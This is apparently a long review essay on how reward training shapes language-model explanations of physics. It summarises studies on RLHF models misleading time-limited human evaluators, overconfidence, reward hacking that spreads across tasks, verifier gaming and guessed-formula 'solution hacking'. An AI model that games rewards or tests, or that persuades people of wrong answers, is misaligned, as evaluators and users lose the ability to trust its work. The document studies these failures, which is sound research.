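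A more capable policy does not necessarily recover from a flawed reward either. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) trained models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters in small text-based grid worlds, where the visible reward omits part of what the designer wants. Training widened the gap between the visible reward and the hidden one. They attribute this to the models' initial competence, since a model that starts with a decent way to earn reward settles on it before trying the intended one. A policy that can already write a persuasive paragraph about Archimedes' principle may likewise settle on persuasive writing before it tries to get the physics right.

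### Wrong answers that convince more people

None of these experiments used human judges, so they don't show whether the optimised answers would fool a person or only a reward model. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with 45 paid evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They distinguish the true reward from the human reward, which is whether an evaluator with limited time accepts an answer. Training used an automatic stand-in for the human reward.

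In one task, the model answered questions about long passages, averaging about 5,000 tokens, by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The researchers tried two reward models for this task. One was specific to the task and imitated people's judgements of such arguments. The other was general and learned from 38,716 comparisons by users of the website Chatbot Arena. In the other task, the model wrote programs. Evaluators in a pilot study typically checked a program with two or three simple tests, so the training reward was 1 if the program passed the two easiest tests and 0 otherwise. A program counted as correct only if it passed all its tests, 34 on average.

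The 35 evaluators for the reading task were native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to judge each program, and could write and run their own tests. Everyone earned more for correct judgements, and nobody knew whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

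| Training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three set-ups. The last column is the false positive rate, computed on questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so it doesn't simply reflect a different mix of questions. The evaluators also kept up their effort, using the full three minutes on the reading questions in both conditions and spending slightly longer on the programs from the trained model.

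The evaluators' comments suggest what changed. Before training, the model often invented irrelevant evidence or switched from defending one option to defending the other, and evaluators noticed. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more plausible. In a question about academic publishing, the trained model backed the wrong option with made-up statistics, and an evaluator wrote, "Agree! statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct." The trained model's faulty programs were harder to read and more often passed the evaluators' own tests. One program passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full test set. The program the model wrote for the same problem before training passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test.

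Wen and colleagues also trained a control model on the true reward. Correctness improved, approval rose only slightly or even fell, and the false positive rate rose much less. On the reading task, this model's explanations were generally unconvincing, and evaluators often marked themselves as unsure. Because the models differed in the reward they were trained on, comparing them gives better evidence that the reward caused the persuasive errors than surveying finished models would.

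Both models, Llama 2 and DeepSeek-Coder, were small, at 7 billion parameters each, and are now very old. Neither task involved physical reasoning. The experiment also has a more serious problem.

### What the model and its judge could see

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) set out to build on Wen and colleagues' code and noticed that the trained reading models gave the same answer letter about 98% of the time. They report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the code had cut the passages to 482 tokens. GPT-4o, which they used as a check, rated 86% to 88% of the shortened passages as lacking the information needed to answer. The reward models were given only the question, the options and the argument, without the passage. So the policy usually couldn't work out the right answer, and the reward model could score an argument only by how it sounded.

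Chandna and colleagues repaired the set-up for the general reward model by giving it and the policy the full passage, switching to Llama 3.1, and having the policy reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas Wen and colleagues had found no improvement. When they truncated the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the gain came from restoring the full passages. Even with truncated passages, accuracy no longer fell as the proxy reward rose, which suggests that the original decline was sensitive to the set-up.

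Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, the task-specific reward or the programming experiment. The code for the programming experiment also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense, unreadable style. Wen replied that the reward model's limited view was deliberate, because the human judges in earlier work hadn't seen the whole passage either. Chandna and colleagues point out that those judges had other sources of information.

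Evaluators did accept more wrong answers after training, so the criticism mainly affects how to interpret the human results. The model they judged usually lacked the information to answer correctly, and it was trained on a reward that couldn't measure correctness. The results are therefore a poor guide to preference training in general, but a better guide to the special case of rewards with this flaw. The control complicates the criticism a little, because correctness rose under the true reward, so the task can't have been completely unlearnable. However, Wen and colleagues don't report how much of the rise came from the few passages with enough information.

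Physics questions can resemble either version of the experiment. The pond puzzle includes all the necessary information, so a capable model can earn its reward by answering correctly, as in the repaired version. If the boat owner asks about a "rock" without mentioning that it is oak, nobody can answer correctly from the text alone. A reward for persuasive arguments would then favour a model that picks an answer and defends it over one that asks what the rock is made of.

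A model could become more accurate and still make more persuasive mistakes. Chandna and colleagues' repaired model was still wrong 28% of the time, and nobody has measured whether people found those errors more convincing than the starting model's.

### What happens to confidence

A model's confidence could warn users about such errors if it were lower when the model is wrong. Researchers call a model calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right about 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. To measure calibration error, they group answers by confidence, compare each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that are correct, and average the differences.

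*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six open models with their pretrained versions on MMLU questions, measuring confidence by the probabilities the models gave to the answer options. Post-training raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 points but raised calibration error by 13.1. In the usual chat format, the error rose from about 6 points in the pretrained models to 22. The increase varied widely between models, with the error rising from 5.7 to 10.9 points for the larger Llama model and from 6.2 to 42.1 for the smaller Gemma.

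The chat models were also biased towards their own answers. When the conversation presented an answer as the model's own, the model's confidence in it was 16 to 27 points higher than when the user supplied the same answer, depending on how the researchers asked. Someone who checks the polished pond answer by asking "are you sure?" will therefore tend to get a reply that overstates the model's confidence.

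These comparisons can't separate the effect of preference training from that of the rest of post-training, which includes fine-tuning on examples. A link to rewards is plausible, though, because Fein and colleagues found that reward models penalise hedging. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traces inflated confidence to a small set of components inside instruction-tuned models, but leaves comparing checkpoints from before and after preference training to future work.

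In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) propose a mechanism that follows from the pond calculation. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to match the frequencies in its data, which favours calibration, while reward training concentrates probability on whatever scores higher, even by a little. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B on the same data with different methods. Supervised fine-tuning reduced the calibration error from 0.163 to 0.034, whereas GRPO and DPO made confidence less reliable. The starting model had already been through GRPO, so the experiment is better evidence that fine-tuning can repair overconfidence than that rewards created it.

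The choice of algorithm also seems to affect calibration. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025), researchers trained models to predict the probabilities of random outcomes. GRPO produced a calibration error of 0.24, while PPO, the algorithm that Gao and colleagues and Wen and colleagues used, stayed below 0.01. GRPO's error also fell below 0.01 once the researchers removed the step that divides by the spread of the group's rewards. These results contradict the idea that every kind of reward training makes models overconfident. In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026), confidence was clustered near 1 after GRPO training, but it had been clustered there before training too.

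Even the newest models can have this problem. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six frontier models on one narrow task, identifying a teenager's answer, and for five of them, stated confidence was not a useful guide to whether the model was correct. The test used finished models, so it doesn't show which stage of training was responsible.

For the pond question, the loss of calibration would remove a simple safeguard, which is to ask several times and see whether the answers agree. The starting model gives about three wrong answers in ten, and that disagreement is a reason to look closer. After the training in the calculation, the model answers that the level stays the same about eight times in ten.

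### Whether the habit carries over

The calculation may matter in practice only if a habit of persuasive justification, learned on the topics that raters saw, carries over to buoyancy. This is plausible, since the same weights produce every answer and a confident tone can raise the score on almost any prompt. But a model could also learn to use the habit only on topics where it earned reward.

The most direct evidence on whether a trained habit spreads across topics comes from fine-tuning on examples. *Emergent Persuasion* (2025) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on harmless persuasive text, then counted how often it tried to persuade users without being told to. The rate rose from 23% to 59% on conspiracy theories and from 59% to 72% on harmless matters of opinion, but hardly changed on controversial claims (78% to 77%). So the habit spread, though unevenly. However, the training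 used no reward, and an attempt to persuade need not contain an error.

Rewarding a model for persuading one listener can make it more persuasive to others. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025), a small Llama model trained by reinforcement learning to persuade another model also became better at persuading two models from other developers. This makes it less likely that the Llama model learned only the quirks of one judge. The test involved no human listeners and no change of topic.

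There is more evidence about models exploiting rewards in general, most of it from programming. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), models that learned to cheat on a number puzzle solved in code went on to cheat on two standard sets of programming problems, though less often on the harder set. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), researchers rewarded a model for cheating on one collection of coding tasks, then measured cheating on others whose tests contradict the instructions, so a model can pass only by cheating. Training the model beforehand to have a good character did not prevent the cheating.

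Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, found that learning one kind of exploit can make a model more prone to a quite different kind. When a model learned only to game programming tests, the rate at which it gave in to users' mistaken objections rose from 36.2% to 58.7%. Training a model to give in to such objections raised test gaming from 4.2% to 28.3%. These models were also rewarded for evading a detector, which gave them a stronger incentive to find exploits than ordinary preference training does. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, suggest that models learn a general strategy of satisfying the evaluator instead of doing the task. That would explain the transfer, but so might simpler habits common to both tasks, such as going along with whatever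 the prompt makes easiest.

Physics could differ from programming because a model can explain the pond persuasively and still give the right answer, whereas a model that cheats on a programming test hasn't done the task. If the model knows the physics, a habit of explaining persuasively may change only the wording. The habit would do more harm where the model is unsure and gives a confident mechanism instead of admitting doubt, or where the right answer depends on a condition that makes the explanation less tidy.

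Nobody appears to have tested this directly. A test would train two copies of one model on preferences about history, cooking and other non-physical topics, using a reward that favours fluent text for the first copy and one that gives no credit for style for the second. Both copies would then answer physics questions with known answers, and people would judge the explanations under a time limit. If only the first copy became less accurate, that would mean rewarding fluency had made the model worse at physics. If both copies were equally accurate but people accepted more of the first copy's mistakes, rewarding fluency would only have made the errors harder to catch. Nobody seems to have measured an over-optimisation curve with the correctness of physical explanations as the true reward either, so we don't know how much preference training would help in the pond example before it began to hurt.

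## Rewarding only the final answer in textbook physics

On textbook physics problems, developers can reward only the final answer, which removes the incentive to persuade. The model gets no reward for a confident paragraph about Archimedes' principle alone. However, it gets the same reward for a correct formula whether it guessed the formula or worked it out.

How much this matters depends partly on how often models still get stuck. The best models now solve most textbook problems, although until recently published scores suggested that they did not.

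### How well models now do

Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, tested three leading models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol) on six physics benchmarks, leaving out questions with images. UGPhysics, PRISM-Physics and PHYBench consist of exercise and exam-style questions. Specialists wrote new questions for HLE-Physics (the physics part of a test called Humanity's Last Exam), CMT-Benchmark (condensed matter theory) and CritPt (research-level problems). Physicists then examined answers that the graders had marked wrong and attributed each case to the model, to a grader that rejected a correct answer, or to a flaw in the benchmark, such as a wrong answer key or a question that lacked necessary information.

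Very few of the errors were the model's. On the three exercise-based sets, the reviewers attributed 148 of 152 cases to the grader or the benchmark. On HLE-Physics, they blamed the benchmark for 86 of 98 cases, the grader for 4 and the model for 8. The corrected scores for GPT-5.6-Sol are much higher than the original ones:

| Benchmark | Original score | Corrected score | Questions kept |
|---|---|---|---|
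| PHYBench | 26.5% | 90.2% | 87 of 100 |
| PRISM-Physics | 13.0% | 94.6% | 74 of 100 |
| UGPhysics | 83.0% | 92.1% | 82 of 100 |
| HLE-Physics | 47.3% | 78.7% | 116 of 202 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 61.0% | 87.2% | 49 of 50 |
| CritPt | 32.3% | 87.5% | 54 of 70 |

These figures need some care because, on the first four benchmarks in the table, the reviewers saw only questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt in a separate run. They would therefore have missed any wrong answer that a grader had accepted. The model had up to five attempts per question on HLE-Physics and PHYBench, but only one on the other two. The corrected scores also cover only the questions that the team kept. On HLE-Physics, dropping 86 questions on which the model scored nothing would lift 47.3% to about 82%, so the exclusions can account for the whole rise. Excluding questions is fair if they are defective, but this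 was not always obvious. Across the four benchmarks, two reviewers disagreed about 56 of the 196 questions that they both saw, and a third had to decide.

CMT-Benchmark gives cleaner evidence. Experts reviewed all 50 questions, repaired 29 and dropped only one. The team used the same grader before and after these changes, and the model's score still rose by 26 points.

Faulty graders and answer keys would do more harm in training than in a test, because the policy learns from them. One PHYBench problem asks for the tension in a rope tied around three balls that support a fourth of weight $P$. GPT-5.6-Sol answered $P/(3\sqrt6)$, but the grader gave no credit because the key had the equivalent expression $\sqrt6P/18$. Suppose all eight responses in a GRPO group got this tension right, but the grader accepted only the two written in the key's form. Those two would get an advantage of +1.73 and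 the other six −0.58, so training would favour the key's notation over an equally correct one.

One question in PRISM-Physics asks for an electron's time of flight and offers three options, but gives no distance or speed. GPT-5.6-Sol answered that the information given was insufficient, while the answer key gives 33 nanoseconds. Used in training, this question would reward only guessing or recall. Ansari and colleagues warn that optimising for flawed benchmarks could reinforce such behaviour, though they didn't train any models to test this.

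Their corrected scores also cover only final answers, however the response reached them. The team did not use the part of PRISM-Physics that scores the steps, so a score above 90% does not show how many of the derivations were sound.

### Which method the reward favours

A derivation and a lucky guess that both reach the right answer receive the same reward, so training to the optimum does not change how likely the model is to produce one relative to the other.

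It doesn't follow that training has no effect on how often the model guesses. A response settles on a method before it reaches an answer, and a method that more often leads to the right answer earns more reward. Suppose that a model derives the answer in half of its attempts and guesses a formula in the other half, and that training then removes nearly all the wrong responses while keeping the right ones in proportion:

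| Problem | Derivations that are right | Guesses that are right | Guessing before training | Guessing after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | 60% | 20% | 50% | 25% |
| Harder | 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |

Three in four correct responses to the easier problem were derivations, so training favours deriving, but most correct responses to the harder problem were guesses, so there it favours guessing. The numbers are invented, and the two rows treat each problem separately, whereas a real model carries habits from one problem to another. The example still shows why a final-answer reward can teach good method on problems the model can manage and bad method on problems slightly too hard for it.

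GRPO adds to the effect on hard problems. When only one of eight answers is right, it gets an advantage of +2.65, about twice what each right answer gets when three are right. The algorithm thus gives the most weight to rare successes, which are the most likely to be flukes.

### Right answers without the derivation

Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) define solution hacking in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*. A solution is a hack if its answer is correct but, at an essential step, it replaces the reasoning the problem is meant to test with a shortcut that doesn't establish the answer. Whether a technique is a hack depends on its role in the solution. Trying candidate values is legitimate if the candidates cover every possibility, and citing a known theorem is legitimate unless the problem asks the solver to derive it.

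One of their physics cases concerns the shape of a hanging elastic rope whose natural length is zero, meaning that it would shrink to a point if nothing pulled on it. The derivation is short. Label each point of the rope by the fraction $u$ of the rope's mass that lies to its left, and let the point's position be $(x(u),y(u))$. Because the natural length is zero, the tension is proportional to the stretch, and its components are $Kx'$ and $Ky'$ for some stiffness $K$. A short piece of rope stays at rest only if the tension at its two ends balances its weight, so for a rope of mass $M$,

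$$Kx''=0,\qquad Ky''=Mg.$$

The horizontal position therefore increases steadily with $u$, while the height is quadratic in $u$. The height is then also quadratic in $x$, and the rope hangs in a parabola. (An ordinary chain, which doesn't stretch, hangs in a different curve called a catenary.)

The model in this case got stuck on the tension. It then wrote "let's recall known fact", stated that such a rope forms a parabola, added "I've seen this" and gave a two-line justification. The answer was correct and earned full credit.

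To find out how common this is, Ren and colleagues had experts with PhDs label 300 solutions by GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, including 100 in physics. The experts judged 26.5% of the physics solutions to be hacks. The researchers had deliberately included many solutions that an automatic auditor had flagged, and after correcting for this, they estimate that about 22% of the three models' physics solutions are hacks. Only one expert labelled each solution and later reviewed their own labels, so the study doesn't measure how often two physicists would agree.

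Despite the definition, these rates also count shortcuts that led to wrong answers, because the labels concern only the method. The more relevant figure for a final-answer reward is what Ren and colleagues call derivation-adjusted accuracy, the share of all solutions that are both correct and free of shortcuts. It is the ordinary accuracy multiplied by the share of correct answers that are not hacks. Across mathematics, physics and chemistry, GPT-5.5 got 48.1% of the problems right, and a panel of AI judges flagged 21.0% of those right answers, which gives

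$$48.1\%\times(1-0.21)=38.0\%.$$

Kimi-K3 got slightly fewer right, 46.9%, but the judges flagged only 11.0% of them, so its adjusted accuracy is higher, at 41.7%.

The judges are a weak point, because they caught only 58% of the physics hacks that the experts had confirmed. They missed the rest mainly because spotting an unsupported formula often requires redoing the physics. They classed 66% of the physics hacks they found as guessed formulas. That share seems plausible given how physics problems work, but when an earlier auditor and an expert had both flagged a solution, they agreed on the type of shortcut less than half the time.

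In physics, guessing seems to work poorly. On a hard set of problems, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro together got 28.1% of the physics right, or 26.7% after adjustment. The judges flagged 10.1% of all physics solutions as shortcuts, but only about 5% of the correct ones. By this count, shortcuts reached the right answer about one time in seven, compared with three times in ten for other solutions. A formula recalled from memory can be wrong in many ways, whereas a model searching for an integer can check each candidate. If these rates are roughly right, answer-only scoring exaggerates ability much less in physics than in mathematics, although the hacks that the judges missed would widen the gap between the raw and adjusted scores.

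Ren and colleagues also tried telling the models not to take shortcuts. Their strictest instruction asked for the planned derivation first, then for a label on each key step as derived or guessed, and let the model say that it couldn't solve the problem rigorously. In physics, the share of flagged solutions fell from 10.1% to 4.3%, but accuracy also fell by 6.9 points. Most of that loss, 5.8 points, came from models giving up on problems for which the judges would have accepted their solutions as properly derived. Another version, which only required proof that the answer was the necessary one, reduced shortcuts by the same amount and lost half as many sound solutions.

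Ren and colleagues only conjecture that reward training causes the shortcuts. They argue that guessing is the better policy for a model that can't find the derivation, because training on final answers never rewards giving up but sometimes rewards a guess. Their comparison of model versions doesn't settle whether they are right. Shortcuts became less frequent from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 and from Gemini 2.5 Pro to 3.1 Pro, but more frequent from Claude Opus 4.7 to 4.8. Developers changed many things between these versions, and nobody outside the companies knows how much of the training used final-answer rewards.

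### Whether the written reasoning matters

Testing the conjecture requires comparing a model's reasoning before and after training. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in small models, using two measures.

Causal importance of reasoning measures whether the reasoning affects the model's answer. The researchers cut the reasoning off after each token and force the model to answer at once. If $p_k$ is the probability of the model's eventual answer after $k$ tokens, and $p_T$ its probability after all $T$, then

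$$\mathrm{CIR}=\frac1T\sum_{k=1}^{T}\mathrm{JS}\big(p_k,\,p_T\big),$$

where JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. If a model would already answer that the pond's level falls before writing a word about the stone, and nothing it writes changes that, the score is zero and the explanation is a justification after the fact.

Sufficiency of reasoning measures whether the text gives a reader enough to work out the answer. The researchers delete the answer from the reasoning and ask another model, GPT-4o mini, to work it out from the rest, once with the question and once without it. The score is 1 if the model gives the same answer both times and 0 otherwise. The test is lenient because reasoning that skips steps can still pass.

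Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with a final-answer reward on each of 40 tasks. The tasks included number puzzles, matrix operations and some geometry, but no physics. Accuracy generally improved, but causal importance fell on 19 tasks and sufficiency fell on 17. Causal importance ended below 0.1 on 18 tasks. On one matrix task, the model became more accurate while its reasoning shrank to restating the required operations, without any of the intermediate matrices.

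A simple explanation is that the model never needed the reasoning. To check this, copies of the model were trained to answer directly. On tasks where both scores had ended low, the copies without reasoning were about as accurate, averaging 5 points higher. On the other tasks, reasoning gave an 18-point advantage. Since the reward didn't depend on the text of the reasoning, training did not encourage the model to keep it informative where it made no difference to the answer.

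The pattern differs when the model has a lot to learn. Causal importance and sufficiency reliably rose on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. Both also rose on the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems, where training raised accuracy from 11% to 56%. Challenging physics problems are probably more like these tasks than like the matrix task, because few models can produce a multi-step numerical answer straight away.

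Even then, higher scores don't make the reasoning correct. Yu and colleagues print the model's solution to a MATH problem about the area where $y\ge|x|$ and $y\le3-|x|$. The region is a square with corners at (0, 0), (1.5, 1.5), (0, 3) and (−1.5, 1.5), and its area is 4.5. The model wrote a vague plan before training and a detailed derivation afterwards, but the derivation describes the region as a triangle with a base of 6 and a height of 1.5. Two of the triangle's corners lie outside the region, but its area is also 4.5. The derivation gets full marks under the final-answer reward, and it would probably do well on sufficiency too, because a reader could easily recover the answer from it.

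The researchers tried two remedies. In one, they fine-tuned the model on examples of worked reasoning from a stronger model before the reward training. They chose eight tasks where causal importance and sufficiency had both been close to zero. Without the examples, causal importance ended at about 0.05 and sufficiency below 0.1. With 64 examples, the scores reached about 0.4 and 0.65 respectively, and accuracy also improved. Even two examples helped somewhat.

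The other remedy was to add either measure to the reward, which needs no examples. This raised both scores and left accuracy about the same. The researchers worried that the model would copy the question into its reasoning to make it self-contained, but sufficiency still improved after they removed any paraphrase of the question.

In one of the less reassuring printed results, the model trained for causal importance had to find the smallest number of swaps that would make a string of ones and zeros alternate. It produced two long lists of unexplained numbers and concluded that the answer was 557. The added reward favoured reasoning that influenced the answer, and these lists may well have done so. This is only one example, but it illustrates how such a reward can encourage invented calculations.

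### A checker that accepts lists

Yu and colleagues' rewards checked the answer properly, but in some tasks the answer is itself a rule or formula, and the checker can test it only on a few cases. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) used puzzles in which a model sees labelled trains and has to find a rule such as "a train goes east if it carries a red car". Some models instead listed the eastbound trains by name. A checker that only compares the resulting labels accepts such a list. A stricter checker renames the trains first, so a real rule still works but the list fails.

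The researchers trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model, changing only the checker that supplied the reward. With the weak checker, the reward kept climbing after about 250 steps while the score from the strict checker levelled off, and by step 500 they were about 3.5 points apart on a ten-point scale. When the strict checker supplied the reward, the two scores stayed close together. This is good evidence that the reward caused the shortcut, at least in this narrow domain. Among finished models, GPT-5 nano used the shortcut in 368 of 1,000 puzzles and GPT-5 in only 4. The models that had not trained on verifiable rewards, as far as Helff and colleagues could tell, never used it.

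A physics formula that fits only the numbers in one problem is like the list of trains, and changing those numbers is like renaming the trains.

### Is a correct answer enough?

When a problem's conditions are known and fixed, a model that reliably gives the right answer is useful however it got there. Physicists use remembered formulas all the time, such as the law of buoyancy, without rederiving them. But a remembered formula works as well as a derivation only until one of the conditions changes.

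The hanging rope shows how that happens. If the rope has a nonzero natural length, the tension is no longer proportional to $x'$ and $y'$, so the horizontal position no longer increases linearly with $u$ and the curve is not a parabola. Anyone who did the derivation can see which step fails, but someone who remembers only that elastic ropes hang in parabolas will still answer that the curve is a parabola.

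In *Physical regime changes expose formula misuse in large language models*, Ran, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured such failures in atmospheric and environmental science. They took 72 cases in which a standard formula holds only under some conditions, and wrote pairs of problems that differ only in whether it holds. One pair concerns radiative forcing, the extra energy that added carbon dioxide traps. Near the pre-industrial level of 280 parts per million, each extra part per million adds about the same forcing, so a linear formula works. If the concentration doubles, the linear formula gives 5.35 watts per square metre, but the correct logarithmic formula gives 3.71.

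Across 16 configurations of open models, accuracy was 13 to 57 percentage points lower on problems where the standard formula didn't hold. Between 32% and 69% of the wrong answers were within 2% of the value that formula gives, so the models were often applying the wrong formula correctly. Warning the models that the formula didn't hold raised accuracy by at most 8.4 points, while stating the right formula closed most of the gap. DeepSeek V4 Flash sometimes judged the standard formula invalid when asked, but its wrong answers matched that formula's value just as often in those cases.

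Other tests of finished models support the same conclusion. In *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026), models solved only 42% of the problems that pushed an approximation beyond its valid range. On the clearest one, seven of nine configurations returned the exact wrong value the researchers had predicted. *SciCode-Verified* (2026) describes a programming problem that specifies a non-standard set of equations. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8 all replaced them with the textbook version without mentioning it.

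Older evidence from tests that change a problem's numbers is harder to interpret. *ABench-Physics* (2025) reports an average drop of 22.5% when models moved from fixed problems to ones with varying numbers. But the two sets contained different problems, and a model had to solve every variant of a varying problem to get credit. A model with a 90% chance of solving each of three independent variants would get all three right only 73% of the time, even if it never relied on memory.

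The best models have largely overcome the traps that Ran and colleagues used. With extended reasoning turned on, frontier models solved 97% to 99% of a set of 46 such problems. They still make similar errors on harder problems. Ansari and colleagues describe one about a projectile that explodes in flight. In all four attempts, GPT-5.6-Sol applied a centre-of-mass argument to the places where the fragments land. The fragments can land at different times, so those places don't describe the system at any one moment.

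Right answers from wrong physics also seem uncommon on simpler conceptual questions. In *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory*, Tufino, Giovanzana and colleagues (2026) gave three chatbots a multiple-choice test on relative motion that had not yet appeared online, and coded the reasoning in all 1,890 responses, including the correct ones. They describe only three cases, all from GPT-5.2 with reasoning turned off, in which a correct choice didn't follow from the reasoning before it. More often, a chatbot misread a diagram in a way that didn't affect its answer. On one question about water in a tilted container, Gemini 3 Flash misread the picture in 23 of 30 responses and chose the right answer every time.

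Ran and colleagues tested how a final-answer reward affects the use of formulas, which the tests above do not show. They trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B on problems from both sides of the boundary, rewarding programs that computed the correct answer. On the 46 traps, which were held out from training, accuracy rose from 2.2% to 16.8% for the smaller model and from 34.8% to 54.9% for the larger one. A random reward gave the smaller model no such improvement on a separate set of traps. Final-answer rewards can therefore improve performance on problems where a familiar formula fails.

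However, the models did not get better at telling when a formula applies. Ran and colleagues asked them whether the standard formula held, and scored the answers by subtracting the rate of false alarms from the rate of correct rejections. On the cases that the models had learned to solve, this score fell by 9.5 points for the smaller model and 15.2 for the larger. After training, 74.5% of the smaller model's remaining errors were near the standard formula's value, compared with 29.8% before, though the errors came from a different mix of cases. A user who asks such a model whether its formula is valid may get a worse answer after training, even though the calculation has improved.

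They also came close to directly measuring how often a lucky formula still works when the numbers change. Before training, they sampled many programs for each problem on which the standard formula fails. For problems the model rarely solved, they took the programs that had given the right answer and reran them with new values. Only about half were still right. The rest had been right by coincidence, but would still have received a final-answer reward. Since GRPO gives rare successes the largest advantages, some of its strongest updates on hard problems may reinforce programs that would fail with different numbers. Nobody seems to have checked whether the model keeps using such programs as training continues.

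One response is to test each program on more than one problem before rewarding it. Ran and colleagues tried a reward that also ran the program on the matching problem where the standard formula holds. This improved accuracy by only 3.1 points over the plain answer reward, and the uncertainty range included zero. Helff and colleagues' stricter checker worked much better because their model could already find real rules some of the time. Although a stricter check can withhold credit from a bad formula, it can't reward a good one that the model never writes. Qwen3-8B had failed 14 cases in all 1,280 samples, and it still didn't learn 13 of them whichever of these rewards the researchers used.

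For 17 cases that reward training had failed to fix, Ran and colleagues randomly assigned zero to four correct programs as worked examples for the model to study before the same reward training. Accuracy afterwards was 61 points higher with examples than without, and much of the improvement came during the reward training itself. Adding a reward for correctly judging whether the standard formula applies also made the models much better at that judgement, including on cases outside the training set.

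Some physics benchmarks now grade more than the final answer. *PHYRD* (2026) withholds full credit for a correct formula if the question asked for its derivation. *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (2026) has an AI judge check whether the final answer follows from the derivation, but tells the judge to ignore whether the answer is correct. This kind of consistency is easier to check than whether the physics is right, but a consistent derivation can still start from a false premise, so the check would pass an explanation like "The sinking stone presses the water down, so the level falls."

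## Rewarding the explanation through rubrics and AI judges

A model learns nothing from a final-answer reward on a problem it gets wrong every time, as small models often do when they start training on hard physics problems. Yet wrong solutions usually contain some correct work. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that 49.9% of the steps in responses with a wrong answer were correct, and 18.2% of the steps in responses with a right answer were wrong. Scoring the explanation lets a developer reward good reasoning and penalise bad reasoning regardless of the final answer.

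Many physical questions, like the boat owner's about the low bridge, also have no reference answer that a program could compare a response with. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) describes rubrics as a way to extend reinforcement learning to such questions, where quality depends on correctness, completeness, relevance and safety.

Rubrics can target solution hacking too. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) uses a separate rubric for each mathematics problem, with criteria that penalise known faults such as the "miracle step", a jump to the answer that the earlier steps don't support. The model that recalled the shape of the hanging rope would lose marks under a rubric like this.

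So there are good reasons to score explanations. The trouble is that some marks are much easier to earn than others.

### A rubric for physics problems

*Reward Design for Physical Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, by Lilienthal, Mukherjee and Horawalavithana, is the closest controlled test of rubric rewards in physics. They trained two small models that take both images and text, Gemma 4 E2B and the 7-billion-parameter Molmo 2, on about 2,000 problems from PhyX, a collection of physics questions with pictures. They tested several rewards, training each model in a separate run for each reward, using GRPO with eight responses per problem.

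For the rubric reward, the model writes its reasoning, answer, unit and governing principle in separate fields. The judge, OpenAI's open model GPT-oss 120B, sees the reference answer and gives up to two points each for correctness and reasoning, and one each for the principle and the unit. It marks every response three times to reduce noise. With each mark rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the reward is

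$$r = 0.50\,c + 0.15\,p + 0.10\,u + 0.15\,s + 0.08\,f,$$

where $c$ is correctness, $p$ the principle, $u$ the unit, $s$ the reasoning and $f$ the format, meaning the share of the required fields that are present. A response with no valid reasoning has its total multiplied by 0.6, and long responses lose up to 0.05.

This design is fairly careful. It gives half the weight to correctness and none to style, and the judge is instructed not to give full marks for correctness if the reasoning is wrong. The answer "It falls, because the sinking stone presses the water down" would therefore lose marks for both correctness and reasoning.

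Lilienthal and colleagues compared the rubric with two other rewards, one for format alone and one for format and answer accuracy, in which the same judge marked only the answer. They also tried adding a bonus for directing the model's attention to the non-white parts of the image, and fine-tuning on reference answers without any reward. To test the results, they had Claude Haiku 5.5, a model from another company, mark the final answers to 984 new problems. No reward had used this grader, so the models could not have adapted to its quirks during training. It agreed with GPT-oss on 97.7% of the answers.

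### Eight wrong answers

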